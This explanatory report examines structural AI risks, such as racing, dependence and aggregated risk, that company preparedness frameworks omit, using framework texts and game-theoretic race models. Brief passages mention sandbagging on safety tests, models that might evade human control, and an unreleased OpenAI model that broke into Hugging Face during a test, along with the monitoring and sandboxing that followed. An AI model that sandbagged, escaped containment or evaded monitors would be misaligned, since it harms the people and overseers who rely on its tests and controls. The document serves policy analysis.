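# Structural risks from AI that company preparedness frameworks do not address

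## What is a structural risk, and what is a preparedness framework?

A structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is one that arises from the incentives and interactions of many actors, and that no single faulty system or malicious user is enough to cause. A preparedness framework is a published policy in which an AI developer (a company that trains models) sets out which tests and safeguards it will apply, depending on what its models can do. These frameworks deal with dangers that a company can look for in its own models. Structural risks can grow even while every company follows its own framework, because they come from how companies, governments and users respond to one another.

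### Accidents, misuse and structure

Analysts used to sort the harms of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI for an unethical purpose, such as faking someone's voice to commit fraud. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division leaves out a great deal because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers the earlier circumstances that made the harmful step likely. They compared this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

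A rough test for structural risk is whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. Without access to the tool, the fraudster commits no fraud, and a more patient engineer builds a safer car. In a structural case, the risk stays about the same because other people in the same position have the same reasons to act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn a crisis into a general war.

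AI and its surroundings affect each other. AI can change incentives, and nuclear deterrence is the standard example. A state that knows it could strike back after a nuclear attack has little reason to strike first. If AI could use sensor data to locate the state's hidden missiles and submarines, the state might fear losing them, which would give it a reason to escalate early in a crisis. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this as an illustration and leave open how plausible it is.

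Existing incentives also shape the AI that people build. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a person. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, contrary to early commentary that blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

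One stubborn engineer who left the brake on would have saved that life, but one person's choice probably would not have been enough to bring down the number of such crashes across an industry under the same pressure. The result of the test therefore depends on whether it is applied to this crash or to the number of crashes across the industry.

Economists have two terms for what goes wrong here, and a noisy restaurant illustrates both. When the people at one table raise their voices, they make it harder for everyone else to hear. This is an externality, a harm that an actor's decision imposes on others and that the actor does not bear. The other tables then speak up too, and soon everybody is shouting and hears no better than before. This is a collective action problem, because each table has made its best choice given what the others are doing, yet all of them are worse off than if the whole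 room had stayed quiet. One table cannot solve the problem by whispering, because its guests would stop hearing each other.

Both terms apply to AI, the first more easily than the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites sexual images made without consent as a case where victims bear a cost that is not part of the product's development cost. It adds that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that prioritize speed. Whether this is a collective action problem depends on the setting. Competition can lead firms to release systems earlier and test them less, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can change this outcome.

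### Kilian's three classes

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) classifies structural risks by the two directions of cause and adds a class for cases where each direction reinforces the other.

Kilian's "antecedent structural causes" are conditions that exist before the hazard appears. One is a commercial or geopolitical race, which can lead a developer to release a model before testing it thoroughly. Another is programmers' custom of sharing their work openly, which Kilian thinks can give powerful models to people who then undo the safety training with a little further training.

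With "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first and society changes in response. Kilian's main example is the software that selects social media content, which many people believe gradually moves users towards more extreme tastes. Another is a drug-discovery system that people repurposed to design chemical weapons. It produced thousands of candidates in under six hours.

The last class is "deleterious feedback loops". Companies deploy sooner to stay ahead of one another. Governments see AI as a matter of national security and invest public money, which intensifies the companies' rivalry and may shorten their schedules further. Kilian describes the same kind of loop between states, in which American restrictions on advanced chips grew out of mistrust of China and sped up China's efforts to make its own.

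Kilian's examples are uneven. He reports the effect of social media algorithms on politics largely as a common belief, and his chemical weapons case is meant to show how little effort it took, though it looks like plain misuse. He also admits to a chicken-and-egg problem, since each cause sets off others. The feedback loop is probably the most useful of his classes for describing competition among AI developers, because it covers situations with no first cause that anyone could remove.

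### A separate category, or a cause behind the others?

If commercial pressure lay behind an accident like Uber's, structural risk may not be a distinct kind of risk. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, described it as primarily a way of looking at risk. They argued that any risk can have incentives behind it, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, and how far changing them would reduce it. In a later comment under the post, its author went further, doubting that the category was needed because things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture.

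In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival, is structural, like climate change. He argued that calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse implies that somebody wanted it. He expects disaster to come instead from people who accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

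The replies to Krueger were sceptical about his choice of words. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger conceded the point about rhetoric but kept his view of the facts. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep the word "accident" for every case in which an AI does something its designers never wanted, even if they were reckless. Much of this disagreement is about connotation, but Krueger's concern about remedies has practical consequences. He worries that people who think in terms of accidents will conclude that developers should be more careful and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

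Lists of AI risks tend to include structural risk, or competition, as a separate entry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists structural risks alongside misuse, mistakes and misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent). It defines them as harms from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

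*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the largest companies respond to AI risks, gives "competitive dynamics" a separate entry in its taxonomy. But it defines the entry as developers or states racing for advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems, which makes competition a cause of other risks in the taxonomy. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant revised their scores for the same entry after concluding that quite severe harms could start with competitive pressure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes race dynamics as an amplifier of other risks, which seems closer to how the experts reason.

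The choice of definition matters for preparedness frameworks. A company can reasonably leave structural risk to somebody else if it is just a separate category. But if structural risk also contributes to the risks the company does cover, leaving it out weakens the treatment of those risks too, since pressure to release quickly can also rush the tests. From here on, this report uses "structural risk" in the broader sense, to mean risk that many actors' incentives and interactions produce and that no single faulty system or malicious user is enough to explain. An accident or a misuse can therefore be structural too. Uber's crash is an example, because the disabled brake explains little without the engineers' reasons for disabling it.

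### How a framework works

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more have since joined them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, while OpenAI's document is the one called the Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve policies and shows that the steps they follow vary less than their names.

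A company first names a danger and describes a plausible way a model could cause it. The most common choices are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Companies deliberately keep the list short. OpenAI, for instance, tracks only capabilities that meet five criteria set out in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

For each danger, the company then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

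The company then tests its models. Most of the policies commit the company to testing a model's full capabilities, because a weaker test would understate the danger, and most say when testing happens, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. If a model is near a threshold, the company applies two kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and deployment measures limit what users can get out of it. Finally, the company decides whether to continue developing or deploying the model. Under OpenAI's rules, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

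OpenAI went through these steps in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. The Critical threshold for cyberattack covers a model that can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached this level. Before making a final classification, the company isolated the testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights and paused any work on Astra that fell short of the new security requirements. It also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before deployment.

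### Who publishes one, and what it governs

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted thirteen organisations with a framework in October 2025. METR's list two months later had twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. It omitted Shanghai AI Lab, so the difference comes from how each group drew up its list. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, also worked with twelve in September 2026, which suggests that few companies, if any, had adopted a framework in the meantime. Some companies that made the Seoul promise, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not kept it when METR last took stock in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

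The documents change much faster than the list of companies that publish them. Zhu found nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of xAI's and four of Google DeepMind's. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Later versions are generally fuller, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear account of who has the authority to decide.

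All of this concerns one company at a time, and usually one model. The company asks what its model could help someone do, tests the model, protects it and decides whether to release it. Outside assessors also evaluate companies individually. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria for how a provider identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies judge the risk of their own models partly against other companies' models, but these companies are still deciding only the level of their own safeguards.

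Proposals for outside checks mostly follow this pattern. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives independent auditors a list of risks that largely matches company policies and recent laws, and it states that structural risks are "not a design target" of the list. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" more narrowly than *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019), where it means roughly what "structural risk" means here. Under the code, each developer defines risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities.

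A preparedness framework is a procedure for setting one system's safety controls. Google DeepMind defines structural risks as harms that a change to one system's safety controls would not have prevented, which makes them difficult for such a framework to address. The company says much of its technical work will help with structural risks anyway. This is reasonable up to a point, since a model with well-protected weights is harder to steal even when its developer faces fierce competition. But the company's strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly because structural risks are a much larger category and each often needs its own approach.

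## Why do the frameworks' own rules leave structural risks out?

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories" of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. The framework lists five criteria that a risk must meet to be tracked, so readers can check which of them a structural risk would fail to meet.

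### The five criteria

The criteria apply to a "frontier capability", something an advanced model can do. The risk it creates must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a path from the capability to severe harm. It must be measurable, through tests of the model whose results closely track the potential for that harm. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It must be net new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same outcome at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. And it must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to prevent it.

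Suppose several developers each cut their safety testing from a month to a week because the others are about to release a model. A hurried team could miss the fact that its model helps novices make a pathogen, and someone could then use the model in an attack. This path to harm is plausible, and the attack would be severe, sudden and arguably new. But the haste fails OpenAI's measurability criterion, because OpenAI wants tests of what a model can do, and no such test shows how long the company spent on testing or why it stopped. The number of days between the end of training and the release would give some indication, but that is a fact about the company. Strictly speaking, haste is ruled out before any of the criteria apply, because it is not a capability. OpenAI would track the attack under biology and would have no category for the haste that allowed it.

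A company could also test in a hurry without breaking these rules. Every model that the framework covers must go through automated tests. Slower work, such as laboratory studies or having experts try to get dangerous help out of the model, depends largely on requests from the Safety Advisory Group, the OpenAI leaders who oversee the framework. The main text sets no minimum time for either kind of testing. OpenAI explains that it needs automated tests partly because it now releases models more often. Automated tests may well be good enough, but one could not tell from the rules whether a company had skipped the slower work because it was unnecessary or because a competitor was about to launch.

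Slow dependence on AI fails the criteria in a different way. If hospitals, banks and government offices hand over more of their work each year, eventually few of their staff may be able to do it themselves or notice a mistake. An outage could then do great damage, so the path is plausible. The damage could be severe, though perhaps only when added up across thousands of organisations. Whether it is net new is debatable, since organisations depended on software long before 2021, but the wording about scale could allow it. Measurability is again a problem, because two hospitals can use the same model while only one keeps staff who can work without it, and testing the model would not reveal that difference.

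The fifth criterion is a bigger problem. Dependence builds up over years, and for most of that time a hospital could reverse it by retraining people. It therefore counts as neither instantaneous nor irremediable until retraining is no longer feasible, and starting to prepare only then would be late. A more generous reading is possible, because the criterion concerns the outcome once it occurs, and patients would feel a sudden collapse of hospital services immediately. On that reading, dependence meets the fifth criterion but still fails the second.

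### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the ability of a model to change people's beliefs, in version 2 of its framework. It explained that the risks did not fit its criteria and that many of the challenges need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation, and it supported state bills in Florida and California on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

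In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers, because a risk has to meet all five criteria. The only technical explanation he could find for dropping persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which he traced to Meta. OpenAI confirms in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria. Mowshowitz wants companies to track risks long before they become problems. His complaint is about the persuasive power of a single model. A whole economy's dependence on AI is harder to test, so it is even less likely to qualify.

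OpenAI keeps a second list, called "Research Categories", of capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Some do no direct damage but are included because they could undermine safeguards. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. So OpenAI accepts that a contributing cause can deserve attention. Commercial pressure can also undermine safeguards, but this list, like the first, covers only things that models can do.

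AI self-improvement is the tracked category that comes closest to a structural risk. OpenAI worries that research could accelerate until its oversight can't keep up. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the "Critical" level is completing a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. These thresholds would detect a company speeding up, but they don't cover how its competitors would react, which is the structural part of the risk.

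Other companies' lists have the same form. In their 2025 versions, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, while Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered both of these as well as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and models that might evade human control. Google DeepMind added manipulation in the same year that OpenAI dropped persuasion, so frameworks can cover this kind of harm. A company can list a diffuse harm by redefining it as an ability of one model, but this leaves out the part that involves many actors, such as a dozen moderately persuasive products from different companies competing for the same people's attention.

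### The case for a narrow framework

The companies can reasonably defend leaving structural risks out, because a framework can only instruct people to do what is in their power. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend that the company hold back a model, but it cannot control when a competitor releases one. If "competition" became a tracked category, it is hard to see what the threshold would be or which safeguard would follow. OpenAI also says that it sets a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles many smaller harms elsewhere. Adding more categories could reduce the attention the worst risks get.

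Broadening the frameworks could also make their commitments vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" already make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A promise about the whole industry would be even harder to check. California can also now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company has good reason not to promise an outcome that depends on its competitors.

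OpenAI takes up structural risks outside its preparedness framework. In a policy statement, it committed to building voluntary standards with other developers and to arguing for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Handling these issues separately seems right when they need several parties to agree.

A company's limited control explains why it cannot solve a structural risk by itself, but it is a weaker defence for not monitoring the company's own contribution. OpenAI could record how long it tests each model and whether that time is shrinking, or ask its largest customers whether they could manage without its products for a week. Neither requires any power over a competitor. OpenAI's framework already includes a few duties that go beyond its own models. For example, if a model reaches the Critical level in biology, OpenAI commits to "contribute towards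 improved public policy and pandemic preparedness".

### Adding up the risk

Even for dangers that frameworks cover, each company's risk can look acceptable while the combined risk does not. Suppose ten developers each accept a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and their failures are independent. The chance that all ten get through a year without causing one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, which leaves about a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe. Over ten years, that chance rises to about 63%.

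To keep the total risk to 1% a year, each of ten developers would have to accept only about 0.1%. If there are n developers and the acceptable total is P, each one's share is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), which for small risks is close to P divided by n. Each share shrinks when a new developer enters. One careless company can also push the total over the limit. If nine developers keep to 0.1% and the tenth stays at 1%, the total is about 1.9%.

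The 9.6% figure assumes that the developers fail independently. Suppose instead that all ten rely on the same method for detecting dangerous behaviour, and that it fails for all of them or for none. Each developer's risk is still 1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is also 1%, because all ten failures come in the same year. The total would reach its maximum of 10% if no two developers ever failed in the same year, so assuming independence gives a figure near the top of the possible range. If a common cause accounted for about half of each developer's risk, the total would be roughly 5.4%.

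The average number of failures is the same in every case, one per decade across the ten developers, so the lower figures are not very reassuring. Correlation bunches the failures together, which makes bad years rarer but much worse, with no unaffected developer left to help with the response. However, correlation does lower the risk of a catastrophe that humanity would not survive, because that can only happen once, provided that each developer's 1% risk stays fixed.

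Competition also affects each developer's 1% risk. If pressure to release early raised every developer's risk from 1% to 2%, the total risk, assuming independence, would rise from 9.6% to 18.3%. A company that examines only its own model may attribute all of its risk to that model, when part of it comes from how fast other developers are moving.

These percentages are illustrative, and nobody can yet estimate such probabilities with much confidence. But risks can't be added up without at least rough estimates. No framework appears to assign its company a share of a total risk, and the companies are a long way from being able to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Their thresholds often depend on words such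 as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria.

OpenAI considers other companies' models when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, but it treats their risk as a baseline. Under its competitor clause, a competitor's extra risk can be grounds for relaxing safeguards, subject to conditions. If the companies shared a fixed limit on total risk, that extra risk would instead leave less room for everyone else.

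### What the scoring study can and cannot measure

The same study, which SaferAI produced in December 2025, is the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. Its weighted criteria come from a proposal by Campos and colleagues that draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking. The researchers gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion. Siméon Campos also worked on the study, so the benchmark is partly the team's own. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgment.

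Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. This was 54%, three times the median. The gap between the ceiling and the median was widest for governance (75% and 20%) and narrowest for analysing and evaluating risk (39% and 17%). The ceiling is good evidence that stronger commitments are practical, because at least one company has already made each of them.

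The study's scores are much less informative about structural risk, because each covers only one company. The study also scores only whether a commitment is present, not its quality. Twelve companies could each get the maximum score by clearly stating a risk tolerance of 1% a year, and their combined risk would still be about 11% a year if the risks were independent.

Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, which is one way a structural risk could get onto a framework's list. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. In other dangerous industries, people in these roles help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. The scores cover only what companies have written down, so a company may do better in practice. Still, a company without people in these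 roles has less protection against commercial pressure to shorten testing.

### Has OpenAI's rewrite changed this?

The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI announced in August 2026 could have widened its scope. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) attributes the rewrite to Astra's possible Critical rating for cyberattack and to a test in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the change more mildly, reporting that the company was "looking to evolve" the framework. As recently as May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, while publishing a separate document on how its practices fit European and Californian law.

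No updated version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had been found by the end of November 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at the Critical level and linked to the April 2025 version for the rules. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became that capable. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on a framework to codify the company's training practices, which may or may not be the expected update. None of the nine posts dated between 7 October and 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page is a new Preparedness Framework, but the company could have published one elsewhere or later.

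OpenAI's publications since then point to tighter control of its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes the company's controls at each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. During internal use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it protects against misuse and misalignment at scale. These are sensible responses to a model that broke out of a test, but version 2 already called for measures of this kind.

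The new monitoring that OpenAI announced in August checks every token, a small unit of text that a model processes, and adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, according to Constantin. OpenAI now requires it whenever it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because the company had underestimated the model's abilities, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained. A competitor that goes without the monitoring can use that computing power to improve its models instead. OpenAI can choose to accept this disadvantage, but its framework cannot require other companies to do the same.

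## Why would developers who all want safety still cut it?

OpenAI's extra monitoring puts it at a disadvantage only if other developers do without it, so each developer has to guess what the others will do. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps show when that guess leads developers to cut safety even though they all value it.

### Two games with different remedies

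Two developers, A and B, can each take care over safety or rush. The numbers below are each outcome's value to A and then to B, counting both profit and the wish to avoid a disaster. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does best by rushing while the other takes care.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

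If B takes care, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by taking care. A is better off rushing either way, and so is B. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both taking care.

An assurance game, or stag hunt, can differ from a prisoner's dilemma in a single payoff. In this example, a developer that rushes alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a lead is worth less or because the developer worries more about an accident.

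| Assurance game | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A prefers to take care if B does, and to rush only if B rushes, so A's choice depends on p, the probability A gives to B taking care. Under the rule used for such tables in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), A should take care when the expected payoff from care, 3p, is greater than the expected payoff from rushing, 2p + (1 − p). This is true when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from rushing is 4p + (1 − p), which equals 3p + 1 and is always greater than 3p.

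In the assurance game, then, the developers may need only an inspector who can show each of them that the other is taking care. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would only learn from the same inspection that it can get 4 by rushing, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by fining a developer more than 1 for rushing. The inspector's job is then to catch developers that rush.

Developers in a prisoner's dilemma can have reason to take care if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each developer takes care until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. If A rushes first, it gains one point now but loses two in every later round, so the threat of retaliation can deter A if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round, with little opportunity to retaliate.

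Outsiders cannot easily tell whether AI developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. An executive's promise to slow down if everyone else does suggests an assurance game, but an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to make it.

### A race in which the leader wants to be safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

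Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike a rival's success. At e = 0 they do not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by going below s − D. Winning that way is worth almost s − D to it, because that is roughly its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Undercutting therefore pays when

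s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1, where D is its lead, because any higher level would tempt the second team to undercut it. The risk of disaster is 1 minus that level. With a lead of 0.3, the risk is 70% at e = 1, 40% at e = 0.5 and zero at e = 0.3. The technology and the lead are the same in all three cases, and the leader would choose complete safety in each if it had no rival.

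Cutting safety is a collective action problem, at least before the teams learn who is ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model in terms of expected payoffs, which rise in proportion to the winner's average safety. With two teams, e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, average safety is one third and each team can expect a payoff of 1/6. If both promised complete safety, the more capable team would still win and each could expect 1/2. The promise is harder to get once the teams know their positions, because at e = 1 a team that knows it is behind gets nothing whether it promises or races.

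More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the two best are then likely to be closer in capability. More information about capabilities usually does too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety that it would otherwise lack. If capabilities are spread between 0 and 2, dropping all precautions makes up for half of the largest possible gap. With that spread and e = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an average risk of 42% with two teams and 67% with five when all capabilities are public. If no team knows even its own capability, the risk is zero with two teams and 60% with five.

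However, adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team rarely wins against many others. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023). Both results concern information about what rivals can build, but the disclosure that helps in an assurance game is showing a rival that one's own tests are thorough.

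### How much depends on the assumptions

In the racing model, the race ends and only the winner matters afterward. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and note that companies entering a market late often do better than the first to enter. Developers have little reason to cut safety to win the race if being first is worth little.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each unit of safety gained means a unit of speed lost, but not every real design choice involves that trade-off. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, which improves its performance and makes it easier to oversee. A developer would adopt such a method even during a race, so Armstrong and colleagues' model applies best to precautions with no commercial benefit, such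 as a month of extra testing.

A developer's incentive to cut safety also depends on who would suffer the harm. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race over many rounds in which developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The setback hurts only the careless developer, which gives it a selfish reason to take care. This may be a fair picture of a company that loses customers after a data breach, but it is a poor picture of a case where someone makes a pathogen with an AI model's help, because the harm would fall largely on people outside the company.

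An experiment gives the racing argument some support, although people do not always play as game theorists predict. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The game was simplified and left out the boards, lawyers and regulators that a real company has to consider.

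Armstrong and colleagues simply assume that teams dislike losing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for speed. One is the commercial prize, which a faster developer is more likely to win. The other is that each developer counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's example, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served all three would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. The chance would be 12% if speed no longer helped to win the prize, and 33% if the prize remained but each developer counted all the danger from its own research.

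Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. The common rule is also extreme, since it allows only 0.06% of computing power to go to capability research. Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. If that research taught developers nothing, they would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following the common rule. Still, the calculation shows that developers can race much faster than is good for them as a group, even if they don't dislike one another.

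### When safety gets cheaper

Better safety research can give developers less reason to cut safety, but they can also use the resources it frees to build something more capable. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe modelled this trade-off, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains it with a breakthrough that every company adopts. Their systems would be safer at the old level of performance, but under competition each company raises performance until it has given up part of the safety gain, and in some cases all of it.

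Developers may trade some of the safety gained from a breakthrough for more performance. Economists call this risk compensation, and drivers do something similar when they speed up because they are wearing a seat belt. The safety gain remains if companies are already building the most capable systems they can, because they can't trade it for more performance. So a small safety advance may do the most good among companies that care least about safety, since they are the most likely to be at that limit. Total risk would end up higher than before the breakthrough only if two restrictive assumptions held, and Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice.

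In Gan's calculations, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers did not speed up. But they would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the benefit. Safety research is still worth doing on these figures, but an estimate that ignores competition will exaggerate its benefit.

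Cheaper computing can have a similar effect. Jensen and colleagues modelled developers who divide the computing power they buy between performance and safety. When computing power gets cheaper, they buy more for both, and whether the result is safer depends on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. Cheaper computing then makes a disaster more likely if, for the same spending on safety, doubling a system's performance more than halves the odds of avoiding a disaster.

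They also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because that developer no longer has to worry about being overtaken. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely by making the race closer. This agrees with the racing model, in which a larger lead allows the leader to be safer.

### The least cautious judgement decides

Even without rivalry, developers could still take too many risks. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which everyone wants what is best for all, but any member can act alone. Each member honestly estimates whether the action would do good, and whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate.

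Suppose that several developers could each publish the weights of a dangerous model, and that publishing would do more harm than good. Their estimates of the net benefit are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve, and the true value is one standard deviation below zero. Each developer then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publishing is worthwhile. With N developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, which is about 50% for four developers and 82% for ten. These odds apply even though no developer is greedy or careless. Once one developer has published the weights, the others cannot take them back.

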